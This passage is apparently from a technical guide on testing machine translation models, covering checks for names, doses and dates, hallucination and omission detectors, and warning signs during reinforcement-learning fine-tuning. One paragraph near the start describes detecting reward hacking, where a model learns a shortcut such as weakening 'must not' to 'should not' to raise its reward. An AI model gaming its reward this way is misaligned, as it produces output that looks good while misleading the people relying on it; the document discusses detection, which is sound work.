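|---|---|---|
| Reward and an independent metric | The reward rises while the metric falls at two checkpoints in a row | Pause and read the outputs |
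| Output length | More outputs are less than half or more than twice as long as the SFT model's | Look for omissions, repetition and lists of alternatives |
| Language identity | Wrong-language output becomes more common than in the SFT model | Stop, roll back and add a language check to the reward |
| Matches for names, numbers and dates | The share falls by more than it varies between repeated SFT runs | Roll back and change the reward |
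| Spread of rewards within each group | Most groups have almost identical rewards | Stop, or remove those sources |

The language of the output is easy to check and can change a lot after fine-tuning. *MO-GRPO* (2025) reports that ordinary GRPO training on English–Chinese translation produced 68.7% non-Chinese output in one setting and 1.2% in another. The paper's own method, designed for several rewards at once, reduced the higher figure to 5.6%.

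The accuracy of names is worth reporting separately because a general metric can obscure differences in it. The four training methods that Lee and colleagues compared differed by only 0.7 points on COMET, from 88.23 to 88.93, but by almost three points on correct names. Translations of normal length can also contain invented content, as they did in the RIVAL experiment.

The spread of rewards was the relevant warning sign in the Tibetan run that collapsed. Garcia-Estrada and colleagues had added a small constant to the standard deviation as a safeguard, which was enough for about 3,000 steps but not for the longer run. They now consider early stopping on a separate development set essential.

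A reviewer should also read outputs from different checkpoints side by side. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that a single response may look fluent, and that the model's shortcut becomes visible only when a reviewer compares early and late checkpoints. The paper's detection program examines widely spaced checkpoints first, then narrows the search to find where the problem began. A developer can do the same by hand. If "must not" is intact at step 1,000 but has become "should not" at step 2,000, the developer would read step 1,500 next.

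The developer should roll back to a checkpoint from before the problem began, even if a later one has a higher reward. Resuming with the same reward would probably bring the problem back, so the reward or the training data has to change first.

A few hundred sources are enough to detect a switch of language or a sharp fall in correct names, but not a rise in the error rate from 0.2% to 0.4%, which is only one more error in 500 segments. The chosen checkpoint still needs the full paired test, on sources that were not used to choose it.

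## Checking names, numbers, doses and dates

Scores for whole sentences often barely change when a translation gets a dose or a name wrong, so a tester also needs a program that lists the names, numbers, doses and dates in the source and looks for the counterpart of each in the output. This check takes little enough computation to run on every translation, and a reviewer can confirm its results quickly because it points to a specific word. It works well for numbers and units, but names are much harder to check.

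### The item check, step by step

1. **Extract** every item from the source and the output, and label its type (number with unit, date, drug, person or place).
2. **Normalise** each item to a standard form. "2,5 mg" and "2.5 milligrams" both become 2.5 mg.
3. **Align** each source item with one output item of the same type. The program pairs equal items first, then pairs the leftovers by position.
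4. **Test** whether the two items in each pair are equivalent, using a rule for that type.
5. **Flag** a source item without a partner as missing, an output item without a partner as extra, and a pair that fails the test as changed.

Each item in the translation can match only one item in the source. Otherwise, the translation of a prescription with two 5 mg doses would pass even if it contained only one of them.

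In an invented example, a German instruction reads, "Ab dem 03.04.2026 soll Frau Weber täglich 2,5 mg Warfarin einnehmen, bei Fieber über 38,5 °C zusätzlich 500 mg Paracetamol." A model translates it for an American patient as "From March 4, 2026, Ms. Weber should take 25 mg of warfarin a day, plus 500 mg of acetaminophen for a fever above 101.3 °F."

| Source item | Output item | Comparison | Result |
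|---|---|---|---|
| 03.04.2026 | March 4, 2026 | 3 April and 4 March | Changed |
| Frau Weber | Ms. Weber | Same surname | Equal |
| 2,5 mg | 25 mg | 2.5 mg and 25 mg | Changed |
| Warfarin | warfarin | Same ingredient | Equal |
| 38,5 °C | 101.3 °F | Both 38.5 °C | Equal, converted |
| 500 mg | 500 mg | Same amount | Equal |
| Paracetamol | acetaminophen | Same ingredient | Equal |

The check catches the wrong date and the tenfold overdose. It correctly accepts the converted temperature and acetaminophen, the American name for paracetamol. A hospital that wants a translator to review all conversions can use the "converted" label to find them.

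Suppose the output has the right date but swaps two doses, prescribing 500 mg of warfarin and 2.5 mg of acetaminophen. Every drug name, dose and date still matches one in the source, so the check finds no error. To catch the swap, the program has to store each drug and its dose as a single item. That is easy in a table of medicines but harder in free text, where the program must work out which number belongs to which drug.

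Tang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Numerical Translation with Large Language Models*, compare several translations of a Chinese sentence about a company's accounts and call only Google Translate's accurate. Google's translation, as printed in the paper, gets all four amounts right but omits the words "net profit", so the $50 million profit reads as revenue. They also report a model that turned "five out of six" into "six out of five".

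### Numbers

The program must know which language a number comes from, because the English 1,250.50 is written 1.250,50 in German. If it deleted all commas and full stops, 2.5 and 25 would look the same. It also has to recognise number words, digits in other scripts, and counting units such as the Chinese *yi*, which means 100 million.

*As Easy as 1, 2, 3* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2021) tested how well translation systems handle numbers. They inserted random numbers in 25 formats into template sentences and passed a translation only if the number was exactly right. The test covered two commercial systems and several research models, translating between English and Chinese, German, Tamil or Nepali. Numbers written as words were the hardest, with an average pass rate of 70.8%. From English into German, the systems handled decimal and thousands separators correctly in only 80 to 83% of cases.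 Both commercial systems translated "9,756.001 miles" as "9.756.001 Meilen", which a German reader would take for nearly ten million miles. One research model also shortened the whole number 518889 to 51889.

Those systems are now old, but a tester can run the same templates on any model. Wang and colleagues also suggest using their comparison as an automatic check on finished translations.

Tang and colleagues tested nine open models on ten types of number from business documents in Chinese and English. The models translated about 99% of decimals correctly. For amounts with large units such as "million" or *yi*, average accuracy was 81.9% into Chinese and 78.0% into English. The researchers then tried a version of the item check that also corrected errors. An LLM listed each source number with its counterpart in the output, and ordinary code converted both to digits, compared them and replaced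 wrong ones. The table shows the percentage of large-unit amounts translated correctly.

| Model and direction | Plain translation | Step-by-step prompt | Extract, compare and correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, into Chinese | 74.3 | 80.7 | 95.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, into English | 87.3 | 90.8 | 96.3 |
| Mistral 7B, into Chinese | 44.5 | 50.7 | 93.2 |
| Mistral 7B, into English | 57.8 | 59.7 | 95.7 |

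Much of the gain came from using the LLM only to find the numbers and leaving the arithmetic, which LLMs of this size often get wrong, to code. About 4 to 7% of the amounts were still wrong, so a hospital couldn't rely on this method alone for doses.

### Units and conversions

*SALTED* (Raunak, Post and Menezes, 2022) describes detectors for rare translation errors, mainly from English into German. The unit detector uses a table of accepted translations. If an English sentence contains a number followed by "feet", the German must contain one of the accepted words for feet. The detector caught a translation that changed "6 feet" to "6 metres" in a headline about pupils staying apart.

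The first version had a precision of only 72%, because it flagged idioms such as "every inch of the main street", where the German translation correctly uses centimetres. Requiring a number before the unit raised precision to 94%, and filling gaps in the table raised it to 100%. One of the new entries accepts "Morgen" as a translation of "acre". This is fine for a news story about a wildfire but not for a land contract, because a Prussian Morgen was only about 0.63 acres.

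The researchers then ran the detectors on 250,000 new sentences translated by a different system. All 33 unit errors, 4 currency errors and 9 large-number errors that the detectors flagged were real. Of the 67 number errors flagged, 62 were real, a precision of 92.53%. The false alarms came from oddly written fractions, such as "1.1/2 hours".

Raunak and colleagues chose precision over recall and did not measure how many errors their detectors missed. Their description suggests at least one gap, because the table accepts "m" as a translation of "meter" and the detector doesn't require a space around it. Almost any German sentence containing the letter m would apparently pass.

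A detector that misses many errors can still help compare two models, as long as it misses similar errors in both. The researchers trained one model on all their data and another on a filtered version. The first model scored higher on BLEU (32.4 against 31.4) and COMET (42.05 against 38.12). But when each model translated a million sentences, the detector flagged 1,000 number errors in the first model's translations and 503 in the second's.

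SALTED treats "16 km" as a wrong translation of "10 miles", on the grounds that a translation model can't be trusted to do arithmetic. But the checker can do the arithmetic itself. It converts both values to the same unit and accepts them if

|source value − output value| / source value ≤ tolerance

A unit check with a 1% tolerance would accept "16 km" as a translation of "10 miles", which is 16.09 km. *Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation* (2026) gives two Danish examples that would fail. In a school maths problem, "2 miles" became "3 km", which is about 7% too short. In a law question, a "200-acre tract" became "200 acres" in one place and "200 hektar" (hectares) in another, which makes the land about two and a half times as large.

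The 1% limit is only a starting point. A dose given in the same unit in the source and the translation should match exactly. Temperatures need a fixed limit, such as 0.1 °C, because a percentage of a temperature depends on the scale. The check should reject all currency conversions, since exchange rates change.

### Dates and times

The program should store the day, month and year separately and read each date according to the conventions of its language. All-digit dates are the main difficulty, because swapping the day and month gives a different valid date for 132 dates a year. The safest rule for medical and legal translations is to require the month in words.

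*Analysis of Numerical Localisation in LLM Translations* (Kaye, 2026) tested five small models on dates, times and numbers in English and German. The scoring program accepted both British and American date order, so it could have missed a swapped day and month. With a plain translation prompt, the strongest model, Qwen3-4B, scored 81.4% on dates into German and 64.1% into English. Half of each score was for using the right format, so these figures don't show how often a date was wrong. Some of the errors were serious, such as changing "14 Uhr" (2 pm) to "2:30 pm" or dropping the day from a date.

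Dates written in words are hard for both programs and people to check. One model wrote "17/02/2014" as "seventeenth February two thousand twenty four". The parser couldn't read it, so it scored nothing. Kaye describes the value as correct, although the model wrote 2024 instead of 2014.

Kaye also tried the extract, compare and correct method that had worked for Chinese numbers, but average accuracy fell from 50.3% to 26.9%. Two of the models often returned a version of the example in the prompt instead of the values in the text. A simple safeguard is to check that every extracted item occurs in the source or the output. The program should also report mismatches to a reviewer instead of rewriting the translation, because a faulty extraction can introduce errors into a correct translation.

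### Drug names and other terms

Spelling is a poor guide to whether two drug names mean the same thing. Hydroxyzine and hydralazine are different drugs, although their names have the same letter in 8 of 11 positions. Paracetamol and acetaminophen are two names for the same drug. The checker should therefore look up and compare the drugs' active ingredients. It needs a separate list of brand names for each country, because the ingredients sold under one brand name can vary by country.

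*Benchmarking and Adapting LLMs for English–Swedish Medical Question Answering* (Molavi, Su and colleagues, 2026) used this kind of vocabulary to check 10,363 exam questions that GPT-5.4 had translated into Swedish. The vocabulary combined the Swedish drug register, Wikidata (a public database of people, places and things), and disease and procedure names from medical vocabularies. Code inserted the registered drug names and restored missing units. LLMs then looked for other errors and proposed corrections. Code rejected any correction that lost a number, and models from three families voted on the rest.

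The process corrected 1,063 translations. In another 624, the models confirmed an error but did not agree on a correction. These counts don't show how accurate the drug-name check was, because they cover all kinds of error and the judges were models rather than clinicians. The researchers still had a good reason to use outside vocabularies, as they note that a model checking its own work tends to flag correct Swedish and make terms more like English.

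For other languages, a tester could start with the Unified Medical Language System (UMLS), which links names for the same medical concept. In *MedCOD*, Salim, Fu and colleagues (2025) used it to give LLMs vocabulary hints for English–Spanish translation, and also had GPT-4o-mini produce translations and synonyms. A pharmacist should review any machine-generated entries before a checker uses them, because a wrong entry would make the checker accept the same mistake every time.

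An organisation that has an archive of translations can build a glossary from it. Iwakawa, Kudo and colleagues (2025), in *KIKIS at WMT 2025 General Translation Task*, had an LLM pick out rare terms, found them in existing English–Japanese translations and extracted their Japanese counterparts. The glossary had 365 English entries with an average of 1.9 Japanese translations each. Adding these to the translation prompt did not consistently change MetricX or XCOMET scores, although it corrected some terms, such as "facial scrub". Counting how often the output uses an approved term would be a better test of the glossary.

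### People and places

Many names have an established form in the other language. *TailNLG* (2026) told its annotators to accept a translated name if people commonly use it in the target language. "Christ the Redeemer" is correct for the Italian "Cristo Redentore", but "Wolfy Albert" is wrong for "Lupo Alberto". No spelling rule can make that distinction, so the program needs a list of accepted names.

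This invented sentence is in the style of a German court file: "Das Amtsgericht München verurteilte Jan Kowalski am 12. Mai 2025, Maria Huber 1.250,50 Euro zu zahlen." The system translates it as: "On 12 May 2025, Munich Local Court ordered Maria Huber to pay Jan Kowalski €1,250.50." The names, amount and date all match the source, but the translation reverses who must pay whom.

The check looks up München and accepts Munich as its translation, and the date, the amount and both people's names also match. But the translation says Huber must pay Kowalski, when the court ordered Kowalski to pay Huber. Checking each item separately can't detect this serious error, so it has to be combined with a test of the whole sentence. A rule that required an exact copy of every name would do even worse, because it would wrongly flag Munich and still miss the reversal.

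Conia, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SemEval-2025 Task 2*, describe a competition in which 25 teams submitted final results on XC-Translate, the test set that Zhou and colleagues used for their name-match reward. The name score was the percentage of outputs with an accepted name. The best system that was told which Wikidata entry the name referred to scored 89.1%, while the best system without that help scored 77.1%. A checker must also work out which person or place a name refers to before it can look up the accepted forms. Singh, Goyal and Tiwary (2025), in *silp_nlp at SemEval-2025 Task 2*, likewise found that their results depended heavily on how well the program recognised names.

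General quality scores were a poor guide to name accuracy here too. One system scored 91.8 on COMET and got 77.1% of names right, while another scored 91.7 and got 45.3% right.

Conia and colleagues report that some systems translated a name literally even when given the right one, and others used the supplied name without the right grammatical ending. *CHILL at SemEval-2025 Task 2* (2025) describes a system that scored 88.5% by having GPT-4o check its own translation for the supplied name and revise it if necessary. A string check would take less compute and be more independent of the translation model, but it must accept inflected forms, such as the Polish "Kowalskiego" for "Kowalski".

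These figures measure translation systems, not checkers. Most of the names belonged to films, books and other works, and only about 11% belonged to people. A legal case usually involves few parties, so a lawyer can approve a list of names in a few minutes. The list should use the spellings on official documents, because a Russian name can have several reasonable English spellings, such as Yulia and Iuliia.

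Long documents also need a consistency check. *SEATauBench* (2026), a benchmark translated into Southeast Asian languages, checks for one product name with several translations and for different names with the same translation. The second would be especially dangerous in a list of medicines. *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (2026) uses an LLM to list recurring names and terms and compare how the translation renders each one. A name that is wrong in the same way throughout passes this check, so the check can't replace a comparison with the source.

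### Rules based on capitals and digits

Without a list of names, a developer might try to recognise name errors by their appearance. For REBEAL, Kim and colleagues tested four rules for doing this on English–Russian, English–Spanish and Hebrew–English translations. Professional annotators had already marked the errors, so the rules only had to identify which ones involved names.

| Sign of a name error | Errors flagged | Overall precision | Range across language pairs |
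|---|---|---|---|
| Capitalised word in the marked text | 600 | 0.64 | 0.00–0.65 |
| Capitalised source word in the marked text | 81 | 0.26 | 0.15–0.32 |
| Capitalised source word missing from the translation | 3,952 | 0.18 | 0.06–0.20 |
| Digit or number word in the marked text | 173 | 0.15 | 0.04–0.28 |

The best rule had a precision of 0.65 for Hebrew–English but 0.00 for English–Spanish. The researchers also estimated the number of name errors in each language pair's human references from the precision measured on the other two pairs. The estimate was close for English–Russian (about 20, when the true number was 21) but too low for English–Spanish (8, when it was 15) and Hebrew–English (0, when it was 55).

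Kim and colleagues conclude that precision depends on the language pair rather than the rule. Part of the variation may reflect how common name errors are. Name errors made up 16.5% of the errors in machine translations from Hebrew into English, but only 1.4% from English into Spanish. A rule that flagged 80% of name errors and 10% of other errors in both pairs would have a precision of 61% for Hebrew–English and 10% for English–Spanish.

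The results are a good reason not to rely on capital letters, but they provide little evidence about checks that use approved names, and even less about number checks. The digit rule counted as right only if the annotators had classed the error as a wrong name, so correctly flagging a number error could count against it.

### Choosing a method

The program can find and compare items with fixed rules, a word aligner or an LLM.

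| Method | Cost | Coverage | Languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| String rules and lists | Almost free to run, but people must write and maintain the lists | Numbers, units, dates and listed names | Each language pair needs its own tables |
| Word alignment | Low, using a small neural network | Finds the likely counterpart of almost any word, but can't tell whether it is correct | Many languages, though less reliable in those with little training data |
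| LLM asked about each item | Highest, with at least one request per sentence | Can also handle aliases, inflected names and spelled-out numbers | Many languages, but least reliable in those the LLM translates poorly |

Rules work best for doses, dates and reference numbers, where a tester can define exactly what counts as a match, but they are harder to extend to new languages than alignment is. *Automating Behavioral Testing in Machine Translation* (2023) notes that most hand-built tests of this kind take a lot of human effort to expand. Raunak and colleagues used alignment to detect missing content and found that their English–German settings also worked for Russian, Dutch, Danish, Swedish and Spanish. But because an aligner may pair heparin with warfarin, testers should use it only to find the corresponding word, then check the pair against a drug list.

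An LLM is most useful for items that rules can't match. Asking it to copy the translation of "2,5 mg" from the output, or to answer "none" if there isn't one, is safer than asking whether the dose is correct. Code can then confirm that the copied words appear in the output and compare the amounts. For names, the code can compare the copied words with the approved list.

Running the rules first leaves fewer pairs for a model to review. *SEATauBench* ran simple checks on 11,416 pairs of source and translation and sent 974 of them (8.5%) to a model for closer review. The tester should also check a random sample of the pairs that don't go to the model.

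A person should review the remaining flags, because a missing match can result from an error in the checker. *En-ViMedNER* (2026) links medical terms in English sentences to their Vietnamese translations and flags any term that has no match. Annotators then determine whether, for example, the translation left out an abbreviation or the program marked the wrong words as the term.

Before using the checker to compare models, the tester should try it on planted errors, as a developer would test a reward, and record results separately for doses, dates, drugs and names. Planted errors may be easier to find than real ones, so the test needs both. The tester can collect real errors as SALTED did, by replacing units in source sentences, such as "43 mm" with "43 feet", and translating the new sentences. SALTED produced 204,029 new sentences this way, and its detector flagged 4,503 unit errors in their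 translations.

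## Detecting invented, missing and reversed content

An item check can pass a translation in which the wrong person has to pay, as in the German court file, because all the names and amounts are there. It would also pass an invented sentence that contained no names or numbers. To catch such errors, a detector has to compare the whole output with the whole source. Some detectors give each translation a single score, while others mark the suspicious words. Researchers designed most of them to find translations that are largely unrelated to the source, and a detector that does this well can still miss a single changed word.

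### Signals inside the translation model

The simplest detector averages the logarithms of the probabilities that the model gave the tokens it wrote. The result is the sequence log-probability:

score = [log P(y₁) + log P(y₂) + … + log P(yₙ)] / n

Here P(yₜ) is the probability of token t, and n is the number of tokens. A score far below zero means the model gave its tokens low probabilities, as it often does when it hallucinates. But the average can hide a single error. Suppose the model writes the warfarin instruction in 15 tokens, each with a probability of 0.9. The score is −0.11. If the model instead writes "50" with a probability of 0.02, the score falls to −0.36, but many correct translations score lower.

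A variant looks at one token at a time and compares its probability with and without the source:

log P(yₜ | source, prefix) − log P(yₜ | prefix)

If the model gives "5" a probability of 0.95 with the German sentence and 0.05 without it, the difference in natural log probability is 2.9. If "50" has a probability of 0.02 with the source and 0.05 without it, the difference is −0.9, so the source makes that number less likely. The word "day" would score near zero even in a perfect translation, because the model can predict it without the source. This signal is therefore most useful for words that can be known only from the source.

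ALTI traces influence inside the network to estimate how much each output token depends on the source and how much on the output tokens before it. The detector averages the source's share over the whole output, and a low average suggests a hallucination. But if the model translates a dose of "5" as "50", the average may look normal, because the model could have drawn on the "5" in the source.

All of these signals require access to the model, and fine-tuning changes them. If reinforcement learning has rewarded "50", the model will assign it a high probability, so its log-probability won't indicate a problem. A threshold chosen before fine-tuning may therefore stop working. The developer could instead score the new model's outputs with the earlier checkpoint, but the main experiments on these signals used conventional translation models and didn't test this.

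### Comparing the meaning of two sentences

Other detectors need only the source and the output. LaBSE turns each sentence into a vector, and the detector measures the angle between the two:

similarity = (u · v) / (|u| × |v|)

Here u and v are the vectors for the source and the output. The result is close to 1 when the sentences have similar meanings. BLASER 2.0-QE uses different sentence vectors and adds a network trained to predict how similar people would rate the sentences' meanings.

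An entailment model estimates the probability that one sentence must be true if another is. For translation, the detector multiplies the probabilities for the two directions:

score = P(source entails output) × P(output entails source)

Entailment has to be tested in both directions. "Ms Weber must not take more than 5 mg" entails that she must not take more than 50 mg, so testing only from source to output could miss a tenfold overdose in the translation. The reverse doesn't follow, and a good entailment model would give it a low probability. The two probabilities also help identify the type of error. If the source entails the output but not the other way round, the translation has probably lost or weakened something, while the opposite pattern suggests an addition.

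*Detecting and Mitigating Hallucinations in Machine Translation* (Dale, Voita and colleagues, 2022) compared these methods on the 3,415 German–English translations that Guerreiro and colleagues had collected. The table gives two measures. AUC is the chance that a detector ranks a random hallucination as more suspicious than a random translation without one, so 50% is no better than chance. The other measure is precision at the threshold where the detector catches 90% of hallucinations.

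| Detector | AUC, all hallucinations | AUC, fully detached | Precision, all hallucinations | Precision, fully detached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LaBSE | 91.7% | 98.5% | 25.9% | 70.3% |
| Entailment | 90.9% | 98.7% | 24.1% | 60.4% |
| ALTI | 84.9% | 98.7% | 12.5% | 67.4% |
| Log-probability | 83.0% | 93.5% | 13.9% | 31.0% |
| COMET-QE | 70.2% | 66.1% | 14.2% | 6.0% |

ALTI, LaBSE and the entailment model are very good at finding output that has nothing to do with the source. Their precision drops sharply when partly related hallucinations count too. At 90% recall, about three in four of the translations LaBSE flags are not hallucinations, even though this collection contained many suspicious translations.

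LaBSE also missed most errors less severe than hallucination, a category that would include a wrong name or number. Similarity models did well on wrong dates in the English–Greek test, but that test gave them two versions of the same sentence. In actual use there is only one version, so a detector has to determine whether a similarity of, say, 0.93 is low for that particular sentence.

### Eighteen language directions

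Almost all of this evidence came from German and English, so the same group built a broader test, *HalOmi* (Dale, Voita and colleagues, 2023). Professional translators marked invented words in the output of NLLB-200 and omitted words in the source, across 18 translation directions. English was paired with five high-resource languages (Arabic, Chinese, German, Russian and Spanish) and three low-resource ones (Kashmiri, Manipuri and Yoruba). The last pair was Spanish and Yoruba, for which the model's training data contained no direct translations.

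Many of the earlier conclusions didn't hold up. ALTI and LaBSE had beaten plain log-probability in German–English, but log-probability was more reliable on average across the 18 directions. A detector based on unusual attention patterns, which had also done well in German–English, was close to chance at finding hallucinations. The entailment model worked well in high-resource languages but was close to chance in low-resource ones, probably because it was trained on too little text in them. BLASER was the best hallucination detector overall, matching the best of the others in high-resource languages and beating them in the rest. Even so, the best AUC-type score was 0.89 for high-resource directions and 0.79 for low-resource ones.

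Omissions were harder to detect. The best method was a reversed form of ALTI, which measures how much the model used each source token instead of how much each output token depends on the source. A few of the paper's English–Spanish examples show how the detectors differ. In every column, a lower number indicates a more suspicious translation.

| Source | Translation | Log-probability | ALTI | Reversed ALTI | LaBSE |
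|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Kemet." | Correct | −2.76 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1.00 |
| ":::Jeez." | Correct ("Dios mío") | −1.99 | 0.58 | 0.36 | 0.48 |
| Televisions "made in a way to please" the public | Drops "in a way" | −0.47 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 0.89 |
| Two sentences about a tomb | Drops the second sentence | −0.66 | 0.56 | 0.29 | 0.79 |
| "Oh" | Invents the question "Why don't you do it?" | −2.18 | 0.37 | 0.67 | 0.29 |
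| A date and time | Invents a sentence about a social security bill | −2.40 | 0.23 | 0.44 | 0.09 |

The log-probability is worst for "Kemet.", which is correct. LaBSE detects both inventions but rates the correct "Dios mío" as worse than the translation that lost a whole sentence. Only reversed ALTI gives that translation the lowest score. None of the four scores changes much for the missing "in a way". That omission is harmless here, but a missing "nicht" is even shorter and can reverse the meaning. HalOmi grades severity by the number of words, so an omission of one or two words gets the mildest grade even if it turns a prohibition into a permission.

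HalOmi is also a limited basis for choosing a detector because it covers one model, the smallest in its family, and has only 145 to 197 examples per translation direction.

### Words without a partner

Word alignment can distinguish additions, which leave unmatched words in the output, from omissions, which leave unmatched words in the source. Ordinary aligners are poorly suited to this because they are usually designed for correct translations and look for a match for nearly every word.

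*OTTAWA* (Huang, Ghaddar and colleagues, 2024) solves this by adding a "null" word that can be matched with any number of words that have no counterpart. The aligner represents each word as a vector, computes the distance between every source word and every output word, and normally sets the distance to the null word at the median of those distances. It then looks for the matching with the smallest total distance. Suppose the median is 0.7 and "evening" is at least 0.8 from every word in the German prescription. The null word is closer, so the aligner matches "evening" with it and counts "evening" towards the hallucination score. The aligner repeats the process from source to output to get a separate omission score. On HalOmi, OTTAWA was competitive with the leading detectors, and it doesn't need access to the translation model.

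Like the aligner in WALAR, OTTAWA would probably match "50" with "5" and flag no error. It would probably also miss a translation that swaps the debtor and the creditor, because every word still has a match.

The program CheckAlign uses word alignment to detect additions. It flags a translation if two or more consecutive output words aren't aligned with any source word. Vasileva and Sim compared it with their employer's quality model, which they had trained further on artificial additions. They tested both on 197 English–Italian translations, 22 of which contained additions of a few words.

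| | Additions found | False alarms | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality model | 4 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.18 |
| CheckAlign | 17 | 59 | 0.22 | 0.77 |

They had also tried LaBSE on additions of this kind and found it inadequate. CheckAlign missed five additions, each one word long, such as "mozzafiato" (breathtaking) added to a description of a sea view. Lowering the limit to one word produced too many false alarms. Of the 59 false alarms before the change, most were alignment mistakes or natural differences between the languages, such as the Italian using three words, "avranno a disposizione", for the English "get". Only three were helpful explanations that a good translator might add.

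A possible compromise is to keep the two-word limit for most words but flag a single unmatched word if it is on a short list of words whose loss can change the meaning, such as "nicht", "kein" (no) or "außer" (except). This would target lost negations without flagging every unmatched article, but a tester would have to check how often the aligner wrongly leaves the listed words unmatched.

### Marking the faulty words

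Error-span predictors try to mark the words that are wrong. They are trained on translations in which people have marked errors. XCOMET classifies each output token as correct or as part of a minor, major or critical error. GemSpanEval, which Juraska and colleagues built alongside MetricX-25, outputs each faulty phrase with its severity and category. It includes the surrounding words to identify the right occurrence when a phrase appears more than once. General-purpose LLMs can also mark error spans if the prompt describes the error categories.

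*Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* asked four LLMs to give the character positions of each error, but at least 80% of those positions didn't match the words the models had quoted. The researchers had to search for the quoted text instead. A checker that uses an LLM should therefore ask it to quote the words and use ordinary code to find them.

LLMs have improved quickly at this task. *Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation* compared automatic markings with those of professional linguists on 225 test questions translated into nine European languages. Agreement, measured by F1 (which combines precision and recall), was 0.55 for GPT-5.2, 0.28 for XCOMET-XXL and 0.15 for GPT-4o-mini. XCOMET tends to mark more and shorter phrases, which can lower its score under this matching rule, but GPT-5.2 was also well ahead when the researchers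 counted individual characters. GPT-5.2's scores ranged from 0.34 to 0.78 depending on the language, and a manual check found that it sometimes missed subtle differences in meaning. Each language had only one annotator and 25 questions, so part of that range may be due to chance.

The 2026 comparison of four LLMs breaks the results down by type of error. These F1 figures are for English–German and Chinese–English.

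| Error | Two humans | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-OSS-120B | DeepSeek-V3.1 | Qwen3.5-397B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistranslation | 0.37 | 0.35 | 0.37 | 0.32 | 0.34 |
| Omission | 0.36 | 0.30 | 0.14 | 0.06 | 0.15 |
| Addition | 0.26 | 0.21 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.16 |

The LLMs agreed with people about mistranslations nearly as often as people agreed with each other. For omissions and additions, only Gemini came fairly close to that level. Agreement between people was also low, partly because the texts were long and MQM has many categories to choose from. An LLM's disagreement with one annotator is therefore weak evidence that the LLM is wrong.

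About 60% of the translations that should have been in Egyptian Arabic were in Modern Standard Arabic. The human annotators scored these as zero, as instructed. The LLMs had the same instruction but gave them high scores because they were otherwise accurate, a failure unrelated to human inconsistency. A separate program that identifies the language variety would be a safer check.

*HAT* (Chatterjee, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides far more data for training and testing such detectors. It contains 350,959 samples in 38 language pairs, more than 120 times as many as HalOmi, and professional translators marked the hallucinated spans. Each pair has roughly 8,000 to 10,000 samples, divided into training, development and test sets. The benchmark covers automatic translation metrics and LLMs. HAT is about hallucinations, though, so a detector that does well on it could still be poor at finding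 a lost condition or a wrong dose.

### One number for a yes-or-no detector

Many systems only need to know whether a translation should go to a reviewer. Accuracy is a bad measure of such decisions when errors are rare. If 50 of 1,000 translations contain an error, a program that never flags anything is 95% accurate. The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) avoids this by using all four possible outcomes:

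MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)]

TP is the number of errors the detector flags and FN the number it misses. FP is the number of correct translations it flags and TN the number it passes. An MCC of 1 is perfect, 0 is no better than chance, and −1 means every answer is wrong. A detector that finds 40 of the 50 errors and flags 40 correct translations is also 95% accurate, but its MCC is 0.61. The program that flags nothing gets an MCC of 0 by convention.

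The MCC still depends on how common errors are. With the same recall and false-alarm rate, this detector would score 0.77 on a test set that was half errors. Scores from different datasets are therefore only roughly comparable.

Benkirane, Gongas and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Translation Hallucination Detection for Low and High Resource Languages*, compared eight LLMs against BLASER and other similarity methods on HalOmi, scoring each by the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC). They chose the prompts and similarity thresholds on German–English and tested them on the other 16 directions. In high-resource languages, Llama 3 70B beat BLASER by an average of 0.16 MCC. In low-resource languages, Claude Sonnet was the best LLM. It scored about the same as BLASER but missed fewer hallucinations. From Yoruba into Spanish, many of the methods performed close to chance.

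The thresholds for the similarity methods seemed to carry over from German–English to other high-resource languages but not to low-resource ones. The small samples make this hard to judge. For example, only seven of the 148 English–Russian translations contained any hallucination, so each one a detector misses lowers its recall by 14 percentage points.

### Critical errors, planted and natural

A hallucination detector may correctly pass a translation that drops a "not" but invents nothing. Critical-error classifiers are meant to detect such changes. Chopra and colleagues tested a range of them on three English–German datasets that label each translation only as containing a critical error or not. The 2021 WMT data uses the five error categories discussed earlier. The 2022 WMT data is much larger, and about 5.5% of its evaluation examples contain critical errors. Half the translations in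 SynCED-EnDe, from 2025, contain critical errors, which its creators produced artificially and checked by hand. The table gives the classifiers' MCC scores.

| Model | WMT 2021 | WMT 2022 | SynCED-EnDe |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, no examples in the prompt | 0.33 | 0.55 | 0.95 |
| GPT-4o, majority of three answers | 0.42 | 0.48 | 0.97 |
| GPT-4o-mini, no examples in the prompt | 0.30 | 0.43 | 0.92 |
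| GPT-4o-mini, fine-tuned | 0.51 | 0.92 | 0.94 |
| XLM-R-large, a much smaller classifier | 0.46 | 0.87 | 0.81 |

GPT-4o scored 0.95 on SynCED-EnDe but only 0.33 on the 2021 data, so the higher score doesn't show that the problem is nearly solved. SynCED-EnDe's equal split of right and wrong translations probably helps, but it can't explain most of the gap, since the fine-tuned model scored 0.92 on the 2022 data, where errors are rare. Chopra and colleagues attribute the gap to subtler shifts in meaning in the 2021 errors, and to clearer cues and less doubtful labels in SynCED-EnDe. Doubtful labels could lower the 2021 score of even a perfect detector.

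Fine-tuning more than doubled GPT-4o-mini's score on the 2022 data, which suggests the model learned what that dataset counts as an error. It gained less on the 2021 data, but only about 8,000 of the 171,511 training examples came from that dataset. A developer who needs to find subtle errors may therefore benefit more from a few thousand natural examples than from another large set of obvious ones.

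Someone who plants errors usually starts from a good translation and makes one definite change. Natural errors may be a matter of degree, and they often appear among clumsy but harmless phrases. HalOmi similarly compared hallucination detectors on natural translations and on translations from a deliberately disturbed model, and concluded that results on the disturbed model's output were unlikely to transfer to natural translations. Planted errors are still an easy way to reject a bad detector, because one that misses a planted "not" can't be trusted to catch a real one. A detector that passes needs a second test on errors that translation models made by themselves.

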